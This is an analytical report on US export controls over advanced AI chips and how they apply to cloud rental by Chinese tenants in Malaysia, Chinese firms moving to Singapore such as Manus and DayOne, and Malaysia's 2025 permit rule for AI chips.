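The US position dates from an opinion by BIS (2009) on how the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS said that selling computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider is not the exporter if the user exports data that the computers produce, and that a provider does not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

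BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign user who runs a program on an American server sends data in and gets results back, so no software is exported. The lawyer DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services, after those of 2009 and 2011, and concluded that providers did not need an export authorisation to serve users in other countries. BIS still had the first two on its list of opinions in May 2026.

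The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until the November 2026 rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving users remote access to chips that required a licence to ship to the users' country.

Under the 2009 opinion, a US person still needed a licence to provide computing capacity if they knew it would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

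On 13 May 2025, two months after the engineers' flight, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement that applied this kind of exception to AI training. It named three activities that could require a licence when the people involved know that a model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China
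- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has to somebody who will train models for such companies
- helping with that training, if the helper is a US person

All three depend on knowledge of the model's purpose. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not be enough. The EAR also uses "military intelligence" narrowly, for the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of armed forces, so the term would not cover every firm that sells to the army. Published accounts of the hard-drive case do not suggest a military purpose.

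A data-centre operator normally can't see what its customers' models are for, so it is hard to prove that the operator knew. But the policy statement warned companies not to "self-blind" (avoid finding out) and referred them to a list of warning signs. It also said BIS could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had not broken any rule. After May 2025, an operator with a Chinese AI company as a tenant had more reason to ask questions than the 2009 opinion suggested.

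The Malaysian rental also differed from the facts in BIS's 2009 opinion, which concerned customers who used a shared pool of machines over the internet. In Malaysia, a single customer rented 300 servers and sent its own engineers with the data. BIS had warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

If the operator kept running the servers and only processed the client's jobs, the old opinion fits well. If it handed control of them to the client, BIS could argue that the end user had changed and that the handover was an in-country transfer. The new end user would be a company with a Chinese parent, so the transfer would need a licence under the headquarters test whatever the model was for. The news accounts call the arrangement a rental but don't describe the contract, so public information doesn't rule out such a transfer.

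This difference mattered in May 2026, when guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed the headquarters test but did not require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules to stop using the equipment they had.

### Chinese tenants in Malaysia

Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or roughly 700 MW, serves Chinese demand. The engineers' 300 servers would use about half of one percent of that.

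If all 700 MW powered AI servers, it would run about 500,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, more than the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The real number must be well below that, because Malaysian data centres also host social media and online shopping, which run largely on ordinary servers (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). But even a quarter of the upper limit would be 125,000 chips, so renting may have given Chinese companies computing power on a scale comparable to smuggling.

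Nobody can check the estimate of one half, because Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. "Chinese demand" could also include computing for a Chinese company's app that serves customers in Jakarta, which has little to do with training models for use in China.

Nvidia's rules suggest it regarded this business as normal. It reportedly limits Chinese customers to 49% of a cloud partner's services, so a partner with 100 MW could use 49 MW for them, enough for 35,000 chips. The limit doesn't cover operators that aren't Nvidia partners, and Teoh doesn't explain how Nvidia measures or checks the share.

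The largest named tenant is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with the cloud company Aolani to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. That is about fifteen times the hard-drive team's estimated 2,400 chips. ByteDance planned to use the B200s for AI research outside China and to serve customers worldwide.

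According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani would own and operate the machines, and Nvidia said the arrangement was legal if the cluster complied with export controls. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, but Aolani then had only about $100 million worth, and it was unclear who was paying for the rest. The source of the money matters legally because BIS might question whether Aolani was the real buyer if ByteDance paid for the servers and controlled them. Nobody has publicly accused either company of breaking the rules over this plan.

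The other prominent company is Alibaba. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. If the report is right, at least some of Megaspeed's chips were in use in Malaysia for a Chinese customer and had not been smuggled to China, though this would not account for the rest of its chips.

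These tenants also provide a lawful explanation for part of Malaysia's server imports. A Malaysian company with a large server order and a Chinese client could be renting out the machines, though the combination may look suspicious.

Chinese companies came to depend on this market. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) calls overseas rental a "crucial workaround" for Chinese AI developers and says that most of the data centres affected by the new US restrictions are in Southeast Asia. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen" because of those restrictions. This estimate comes from one anonymous source, but it is consistent with the industry's view of how much demand is Chinese.

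### Evasion or permitted trade?

The argument for calling this evasion is that the US controls were meant to limit China's work on the most capable AI models, and a chip trains a model equally well in Johor and in Shenzhen. If the engineers took the weights home, their company gained much the same thing as if it had smuggled 300 servers into China, used them for a few weeks and discarded them. The company also acted as though it had something to hide, by dividing up the drives and changing the name on the contract.

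A company can have good reasons to keep a lawful project quiet when officials in three countries might take an interest in it, so the secrecy is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it looks. The published accounts don't show that the drives themselves were contraband. The Tom's Hardware headline uses the word "smuggling", but no authority has alleged such an offence.

The argument for calling it permitted trade is that BIS did not require licences for general rental for three years after noticing the problem in October 2023. *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the result as rules that restrict where chips go but not necessarily who uses them. A Malaysian operator could reasonably plan a business around those rules, and its government was telling it to make its own commercial decisions. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions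 to the test* (Wen, 2026) says the region's willingness to deal with both Washington and Beijing was part of its appeal to investors.

Another argument for allowing rental is strategic. Washington keeps some control over chips in Malaysia because it can cut off a tenant there, whereas it can't recall a server from Shenzhen. The response to the November 2026 rule supports this argument. Within weeks, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives. That shift also shows a drawback of using the control, since the money now goes to Nvidia's competitors. Cutting off a tenant also doesn't affect the models it has already trained.

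On the public facts, the hard-drive team seems to have defeated the purpose of the US controls without breaking them. That judgement would change if the contract gave the Chinese company control of the servers, or if the operator knew that the model was for military intelligence. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with the new US restrictions, AsiaOne reported. Seventeen months earlier, his ministry had left such decisions to them.

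## AI and cloud companies of Chinese origin that moved to Singapore

The company that sent engineers to Malaysia with hard drives remained Chinese, whichever subsidiary signed the rental contract, but other firms founded in China have moved their head offices to Singapore. If such a move is genuine, the US headquarters test no longer covers the company, and until November 2026 a supplier could sell it AI servers for use in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. The US rules don't define exactly when a move is genuine. In 2026 China also showed that it could reverse the sale of a company that had already left China.

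### What redomiciling changes

Redomiciling means moving a company's legal home to another country. In the strict sense, the company transfers its registration and keeps its contracts and debts. Singapore has accepted such transfers since 2017. Founders of Chinese companies usually set up a new company abroad instead, make it the owner of the group, and move management and contracts to it. Commentators call this a "Singapore flip" or, when they doubt that much has changed, "Singapore-washing".

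Several smaller steps look similar from outside but have different effects under the headquarters test.

| Step | What changes | Does the test still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company opens a Singapore subsidiary | The name and address on the order | Yes, because the ultimate parent is still in China |
| The owners register a holding company in Singapore | The company at the top of the ownership chart | Probably, if executives still run the group from China |
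| The company sends engineers to Singapore | Where some people work | Yes, if the head office stays in China |
| The company redomiciles and moves its management | Registration, ownership and head office | Probably not |

A supplier can check the local company number and directors of a company registered in Singapore, but neither is part of the test. Registration in Singapore also doesn't affect the licence needed to send servers on to China. Since 19 November 2026, buyers in Singapore have generally needed a licence regardless of their origins, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

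### The year of doubt and the May 2026 guidance

From May 2025 to May 2026, it was unclear whether a Chinese company had to move its head office to buy the best chips abroad. BIS had transferred the headquarters test for those chips to the AI Diffusion Rule, then announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

An exporter could read that announcement as suspending the whole worldwide requirement, including the part about Chinese companies, or only the parts that the AI Diffusion Rule had added. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed the second reading, explaining that the requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, predated the rule and so had never been covered by the non-enforcement policy.

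A BIS spokesperson told Quartz that the requirements had "been in place since 2023". Others thought BIS was correcting its own mistake. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes an ambiguity created by the rollback, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) calls it a potential loophole that the department itself created. BIS has the better argument on the text, since a requirement from 2023 was not new in 2025. But BIS took a year to say so, and its guidance referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests it expected some of them to have violations to report.

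Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. NTD reported that the number was unclear, while Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* mentions a claim of hundreds of thousands in its headline. At $30,000 per chip, 200,000 chips would cost $6 billion. Purchases on that scale are possible, but checking the claim would require supplier records identifying customers' parent companies.

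BIS did not try to recover the chips. Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, interprets the allowance for genuine data-centre operators as covering, "until further notice from BIS", even equipment they may have received without a valid licence.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. Xiao Hong founded its developer, Butterfly Effect, in 2022, with operations in Beijing and Wuhan. The agent came out in March 2025 and quickly became famous. A month later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, at a valuation of nearly $500 million.

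Manus moved within weeks. According to Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore had replaced its Beijing-centred structure by mid-2025. City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* reports that Zhang Tao, a co-founder, told a conference in Singapore on 18 June that the company's headquarters was now there, with other offices in Tokyo and California.

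Accounts differ on how much of Manus stayed in China. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost that more than 40 core technical staff had gone to Singapore, and that the company still had about 120 employees in China and was laying people off. Marina Zhang writes that the 120 was the total before the move and that everyone who didn't transfer lost their job. But Fortune (2025) reported that when Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, a Meta spokesperson said Manus would end its services and operations in China, which suggests it still had some there six months after the move.

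The spokesperson also promised "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" after the sale. Manus had not bought out all its Chinese shareholders when it moved its head office. Its early investors reportedly included the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG.

Yicai's *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push* reports that the company said it had restructured its team to improve operating efficiency. This could explain layoffs, but not why the head office had to be in Singapore.

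### DayOne

DayOne builds and runs data centres. It began as the international arm of GDS, a Shanghai-based company that Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* (2026) describes as China's largest data-centre operator. GDS set up the unit in Singapore in May 2022 to hold its assets outside mainland China. DayOne's move was mainly a change of ownership because those assets were never in mainland China.

GDS gave up its majority in the unit, which was renamed DayOne in January 2025, by bringing in new investors. Its stake fell to about 52.7% after a first funding round in 2024, 35.6% after a second at the end of that year, and about 19.4% after a third. The largest shareholders are now the New York investment firm Coatue and entities related to Hillhouse, an Asian investment firm, with about 19.5% each, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), which summarises DayOne's filing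 for a US share sale. GDS kept the data centres in mainland China, and its founder, William Huang, chaired both companies' boards when Asia Tech Review wrote about them.

DayOne rents out space, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers. Its change of ownership therefore does not help a Chinese tenant buy controlled chips, because the test applies to the company receiving the servers, not to its landlord.

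Most of DayOne's income has come from one customer. In its filing, the company doesn't name the customer but describes it as the owner of a leading short-video platform. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) puts the customer's share of revenue at 69.4% in 2025 and cites a report by The Information, a US technology news site, that the customer is ByteDance. By September 2026, ByteDance had reportedly agreed to rent 838 MW of capacity in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for video services and online shopping. Ordinary servers can do much of that work, so the contract is not evidence of a large stock of controlled chips.

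Megaspeed, which US senator Tom Cotton describes as a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned cloud company, was a smaller customer of DayOne. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, had rented 18 MW, enough for about 12,900 AI chips at 1.4 kW each, or about a sixth of the 77,000 chips estimated earlier for Megaspeed as a whole. DayOne was ending those contracts by early December 2026, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

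### How much did access to chips matter?

The best evidence that chips drew companies to Singapore comes from Tabcut, a much smaller AI startup that Wu Cunsong and Chen Binghui founded in Hangzhou and moved to Singapore in March 2024. The Star's *China's AI startups head to Singapore in a bid for global growth* (2024) says they had struggled to find venture capital in China. The reporter describes being able to buy Nvidia's latest chips as "equally crucial", giving chips the same weight as investors and customers. The article also says scores of other Chinese AI firms had made the same move.

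Tabcut moved four months after the headquarters test took effect. Under that test, a Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company would have needed a licence for controlled chips, so moving the whole company had an advantage. The advantage was less obvious when Manus moved in mid-2025, because an exporter who believed that BIS had suspended the test would also have supplied a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

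The claim that Manus moved to Singapore for access to chips comes mostly from commentators. Asia Tech Review's *Manus is moving to Singapore to get access to Nvidia tech again* presents easier access to Nvidia and other American technology as the purpose of the move. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* lists chip supply as one attraction of Singapore, but says reports pointed mainly to tighter Chinese regulation and wider political risk. It notes that Manus had not publicly explained the move.

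Manus probably had more to gain from access to US models than from chips. Ji Yichao, another co-founder, said in March 2025 that the agent used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A company that sends most of its work to someone else's model needs few AI servers of its own. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by firms headquartered there, wherever they operate. A Singapore office gets around the restriction on location but not the one on ownership. Manus has not said that it moved to gain access to US models.

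The desire for foreign investment is a better-documented motive for moving. Seasia's *Manus moves HQ to Singapore, cuts jobs in China* reports that the US Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's investment when Manus moved. US rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, so a company that wanted more American money, or an American buyer, had a strong reason to stop being a Chinese company. DayOne's new shareholders included several American investors, and the company planned to raise up to $5 billion on Nasdaq.

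Customers' trust probably mattered to both companies, since an AI agent handles its users' documents and a data centre houses its tenants' machines. Oracle, an American company, became DayOne's second-largest customer, accounting for about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Oracle might have hesitated to rent from a subsidiary of GDS, though there is no public evidence of what it considered.

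Chips may still have played some part in DayOne's plans. It is working with the Australian company Firmus on a 360 MW AI campus on the Indonesian island of Batam that will support an Nvidia platform, and a Chinese parent would have complicated that project. But Asia Tech Review attributes the choice of Singapore to taxes, grants, political stability and closeness to DayOne's markets. As a landlord that buys few servers, DayOne also had less need than Tabcut to pass the headquarters test.

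### Applying the test to a founder-led company

Suppose a Chinese citizen owns 60% of a Singapore company and venture capital funds own the rest. The company has a subsidiary in Hangzhou with 50 engineers. The founder has moved to Singapore with ten managers. In March 2026 the Singapore company orders twenty AI servers for a data hall in Johor.

No licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination was being enforced then, so whether the supplier needs a licence depends on BIS's headquarters test. The founder's citizenship doesn't count under that test, and the engineers' location doesn't decide it, even if they are most of the employees. If the founder and her managers really run the business from Singapore, the supplier probably needs no licence.

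Changing one fact at a time gives different answers.

| Change to the example | Licence needed in March 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The founder runs everything from Hangzhou, and the Singapore address belongs to a corporate-service firm | Probably | Only the registration is in Singapore |
| Half of the executives work in each city | Unclear | The guidance has no rule for a divided head office |
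| A company headquartered in Shenzhen owns the 60% | Yes | It is the ultimate parent |
| A company headquartered in Shenzhen owns 35% and chooses the chair | Unclear | The guidance sets no ownership threshold |
| The Hangzhou subsidiary takes control of the servers | Yes | The servers are for a company headquartered in China |
| The Hangzhou engineers only log in to servers that the Singapore company runs | Probably not | No general rule covered remote use at the time |

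Some rows are unclear because BIS's guidance uses "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" without defining them. When American courts decide where a company is based for jurisdiction, they look for its "nerve center", the place from which senior officers direct it. BIS could reasonably take the same approach, but the guidance doesn't adopt it. A registered address can't be enough, because any front company could have one.

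DayOne's history shows why an ownership threshold would help. While GDS held more than half of DayOne, DayOne's parent was plainly in Shanghai, so any controlled servers DayOne bought for itself from November 2023 needed a licence. At 35.6%, whether GDS was still the parent would have depended on who controlled the board, and careful lawyers could have disagreed. At 19.4%, GDS is hard to describe as a parent, even though the two companies share a chairman.

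BIS has used a numerical threshold in another rule, the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. It issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that control without such a stake did not trigger the rule, but that a large minority holding or shared directors called for extra checks. A supplier could sensibly treat the same facts as warning signs under the headquarters test.

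The same vague wording appears in the January 2026 rule that set BIS's conditions for exporting chips such as the H200 to China (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must list remote users who are located in China or any of several other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. If a company moved its head office from Hangzhou to Singapore, its engineers in Hangzhou would still have to be listed because of where they work. Whether its staff in Singapore would also have to be listed depends on the undefined wording about the parent's headquarters.

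Manus would probably have passed the test after June 2025, if its managers ran it from Singapore. In March 2026, China barred Xiao and Ji from leaving the country. The guidance gives suppliers no way to tell whether a Singapore company's headquarters has moved back to China when its chief executive has to manage it from Beijing.

### How Beijing and Singapore responded

Beijing objected to the sale of Manus. Meta completed the purchase for about $2 billion in late December 2025, and on 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials noted Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. The travel ban on the founders followed in March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

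On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the agency's statement was a single line and came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The agency therefore didn't say publicly whether Manus's earlier move had broken China's rules on exporting technology, which Marina Zhang had expected to be the main issue.

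Meta complied, and from the beginning of June it blocked Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some user data generated since 29 December, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) confirmed that its founders were running the company by September.

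The order reversed the sale but did not tell Manus to move back to China. It still made moving to Singapore less valuable to founders who hope to sell to an American company. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders and investors, and says that Beijing promised closer scrutiny of foreign investment in Chinese AI companies. A company can satisfy the US test by moving its managers, but Beijing may still consider where its engineers wrote the code.

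DayOne has not met the same resistance. Its investors didn't expect Chinese regulators to target its share sale, according to Semafor's *Global data center operator DayOne weighs IPO in Singapore, NY*. DayOne put the sale on hold in November 2026, but 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划* attributes this to investors' doubts about high AI infrastructure valuations. Beijing also had less reason to object, since DayOne's main assets are buildings outside the mainland and GDS would profit from the sale.

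Singapore has welcomed these companies. In 2023 it gave GDS a share of its scarce new data-centre capacity, before the Chinese parent gave up its majority. Stock market officials later persuaded DayOne to consider listing in Singapore as well as New York, according to a Financial Times report cited in Newswav's *Data center operator DayOne considering dual IPO in Singapore and US*. Potkin, Kok and Fu reported for Reuters that the government was trying harder to attract AI talent, and that companies with Chinese and American ties were setting up side by side. They also warned that this appeal could bring restrictions from both China and the United States. The government's statement of November 2026 condemned companies that use Singapore to get around other countries' laws, but it did not discourage Chinese companies from moving there.

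## Malaysia's permit requirement for US AI chips

Many of the servers ordered by Singapore companies went to Malaysia, which had no rule specifically for AI chips until 14 July 2025. That day its trade ministry, MITI, announced that anyone sending high-performance US AI chips out of Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. But the legal text, read literally, requires a permit only when the exporter knows or suspects that the chips will contribute to weapons of mass destruction. US officials worried mainly about Chinese companies training AI models.

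### From "no evidence" to a permit rule

In March 2025, shortly after Singapore charged the first three men in its server case, Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, described American pressure to "monitor every shipment" of Nvidia chips entering the country, according to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025). He said the Americans wanted servers to reach the data centres they were meant for and "not suddenly move to another ship". Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported that he and the digital minister had set up a task force to tighten data-centre regulation.

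In mid-July 2025, Tengku Zafrul was still saying publicly that his ministry had found no evidence of chip smuggling. He didn't mention that police had opened an investigation in April in response to US allegations. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, disclosed it on 14 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Police were examining whether Malaysia had become a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved. MITI leads the inquiry, with help from customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator.

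The two ministers' statements can both be true, since an investigation can run for three months without finding anything. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that Saifuddin declined to say whether there was evidence to support the allegations. The published accounts of his remarks mention no arrests or charges, and do not make clear whether the inquiry covers Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, whose shipments MITI was reviewing that month.

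MITI announced the permit rule soon after news reports of a US draft rule that would restrict chip sales to Malaysia. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) described the measure as a way to "close regulatory gaps". It also told companies to comply with their international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions, the penalties that a country imposes on foreign firms for dealing with its targets. The ministry was therefore probably trying, in part, to protect Malaysian companies from American penalties. But Washington had asked Malaysia to track incoming chips, and the new rule controlled only those leaving the country, so importing them still requires no licence.

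### Which chips the rule covers

MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) sets the technical limits. It uses the American measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, with the same main thresholds. It also covers two groups of less capable chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A server is covered if it contains any chip that meets the limits.

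Applying the formula to four of Nvidia's products gives these results.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Yes |
| H800, made for China | 15,800 | Yes, because its slower connections don't affect TPP |
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 5,300 | Yes, because the exemption for chips not meant for data centres stops at 4,800 |
| H20, made for China | 2,370 | No, because its density is about 2.9 |

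The H800 result matters because servers with that chip probably fall outside Singapore's control list. The H20 result leaves a gap between Malaysian and American controls, because the United States began requiring a licence for H20 exports to China in April 2025.

MITI's announcement refers to chips "of US origin", but the directive has no such limit, as the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim notes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). The directive would also cover a sufficiently powerful chip designed in China.

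### Which movements it covers

The rule applies to exports, transshipments and transits. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, the version of the Strategic Trade Act that the government put before parliament, defines these terms broadly. Loading goods onto a vehicle or aircraft to take them out of Malaysia already counts as an export. The transit rules apply even if nobody unloads the goods, though a foreign aircraft lawfully passing through is exempt.

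The bill also applies to people outside Malaysia, so a trader in Singapore who arranges for servers to leave Johor could commit an offence under Malaysian law without crossing the border. However, selling a server to another company in Malaysia is not an export, so the permit rule does not cover it, although American rules control such in-country transfers.

MITI set out the procedure in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* and confirmed that it applies in free zones.

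1. The exporter checks the chip against the technical limits. If the chip meets them, or the exporter can't tell, the exporter fills in an assessment form.
2. The exporter emails the form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment.
3. The secretariat decides whether the shipment needs a permit.
4. If it does, the exporter applies for one. The directive requires the application to include the manufacturer's export-control classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin.

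The last requirement lets Malaysia rely on the US licensing decision instead of judging the customer itself. If the US has refused a licence for a server to go to Shenzhen, the exporter can't complete its Malaysian application. The form's checklist requires the US licence only "if applicable", presumably because some shipments don't need one. In 2025, for example, a Malaysian company didn't need a US licence to send a server to an Indonesian buyer with no Chinese parent.

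The form has fields for the chip model, quantity, end user, destination and carrier, and for whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions. It has no field for the end user's parent company or for serial numbers. Without the parent's name, MITI may not be able to tell whether the US headquarters test applies. Serial numbers would help investigators check later whether a particular machine had left the country.

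### What the exporter must know or suspect

Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act is a catch-all for unlisted goods, much like the one in Singapore's export law. An exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods are for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting the development, production, storage or spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do so.

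As in Singapore, that leaves out commercial AI training and most ordinary military work. Rahmat Lim concluded that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to such weapons doesn't have to notify MITI. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* describes the same limit.

In practice MITI goes further, telling exporters in its guideline to submit the form for any chip that meets the technical limits, whatever they know about the customer. In November 2026 the ministry still said that companies must obtain a permit before sending these chips abroad, AsiaOne reported. A cautious exporter will therefore file the form for every shipment of these chips.

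The difference would matter most in court, because failing to give notice is an offence only when section 12 requires notice. Prosecutors would probably have to prove that the exporter knew or should have suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that sent H100s to a Chinese shopping company without filing the form would have ignored MITI's guideline but might not have broken the Act.

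Prosecutors could argue for a wider reach on two grounds. First, the definition includes transactions with people engaged in weapons work, so selling to a research institute that also designs missiles could count even if the chips were for something else. Second, exporters can't easily plead ignorance. W.Media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* quotes legal advice that they must investigate the product, end user and end use, and keep records showing they had no reason for suspicion. But a thorough check of a shopping company would normally find no connection to nuclear weapons and leave the exporter with a better defence.

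Malaysia has also presented the measure to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a control on weapons of mass destruction. Its notification, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), cites the security exceptions in trade law and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep such weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. That resolution supports the narrow reading of section 12 and has little to do with Chinese companies' access to computing power.

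### Why MITI used a catch-all

Malaysia ordinarily controls a product by adding it to its Strategic Items List. The minister does this by publishing an order in the government gazette, and exporters then need a permit under section 9 whatever the product is for. MITI said it was using section 12 while it considered whether to add the chips to the list.

One advantage was speed, since MITI could issue a directive that took effect the same day. It could also follow its December 2024 use of section 12 for ball bearings, which had the same 30-day notice and the same test of knowledge or suspicion, according to the ministry's page of notices, *Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. A new version of the Strategic Items List had taken effect on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the chip announcement, but it did not include the new AI-chip category.

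Malaysia may also have had a diplomatic reason. It supports multilateral export controls but says it does not enforce those that another country imposes alone. Adding the American chip thresholds to the permanent list would have made that distinction harder to maintain. MITI has not given this reason, so it is only an inference.

The chips were still unlisted a year later. Malaysia's WTO notification of 17 July 2026 calls them "unlisted strategic goods", and MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* gives the June 2025 amendment as the latest change to the list.

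Listing would make a prosecution much easier, because the authorities would no longer need to prove anything about weapons. It would also require some brokers to register, since the 2010 bill's registration requirement covers only listed goods.

Some AI servers may already be on the list under 4A003, an entry for powerful computers that also appears on Singapore's list. If Malaysia uses the same performance threshold as Singapore, an H100 server needs a permit regardless of its purpose, while an H800 server doesn't. Yet in June 2025 MITI said that the Act did not control servers with Nvidia chips. Either the ministry calculates performance differently or it overlooked the entry.

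### Three shipments

Suppose a company in Johor wants to send twenty H100 servers to a cloud company in Shenzhen and declares them honestly. Under MITI's procedure, it files the form 30 days ahead and names China as the destination. The US would probably refuse a re-export licence, so the company couldn't complete its permit application. The rule works here because the exporter cooperates. If the company declared the servers to customs but skipped the form, prosecutors using section 12 would have to prove a link to weapons. They might be able to use entry 4A003 instead, but not if the servers contained H800s.

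If the company instead labels the same servers "computer components" and files no form, MITI never gets to assess the shipment. Customs has to find it, perhaps by opening a crate or noticing that the shipment is unusually heavy and well insured for components. AsiaOne reports that MITI has warned that giving customs false information about these goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. Once officers find the servers, the false label makes the case simpler because prosecutors would not need to show what the buyer planned to do with the chips.

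A third company keeps its servers in Johor and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. The permit rule doesn't apply, because the servers stay in Malaysia. It also wouldn't apply to the 300 servers used by the engineers who brought hard drives from Beijing, even if the operator gave the tenant full control. The Act separately bans technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction, so an operator that knowingly helped a tenant simulate warheads could be breaking the law. Helping to train a commercial model is lawful under these provisions.

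The lack of import licensing makes the second case harder to detect. If importers had to register each machine, MITI could ask to see it a year later and investigate if the owner couldn't produce it. Officials now have to use customs declarations to work out what was imported, and the tariff codes on them don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

### Penalties and the public record

An individual who intentionally breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about $2.5 million), or both, according to MITI. The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million. These limits are halved for offences committed unintentionally or without knowledge. The original bill set the same figures as minimum penalties.

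The RM20 million company fine is small relative to the value of a large shipment. It is about $5 million, the price of 17 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each. Singapore's export law ties the maximum fine to the value of the goods. In Malaysia, losing the shipment may be a stronger deterrent than the fine, since the 2010 bill provides for forfeiture even without a prosecution.

The main public evidence of enforcement is the two mislabelled server shipments that Malaysia intercepted in 2026, which resemble the second example above. These interceptions show that customs can find servers leaving the country under false descriptions, but not how many it misses.

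MITI's guidance and the ministers' statements of November 2026 give no figures for permits issued or refused, and mention no prosecution under the chip directive. It is therefore hard to judge whether honest exporters are using the permit system, or whether MITI has ever refused a permit.

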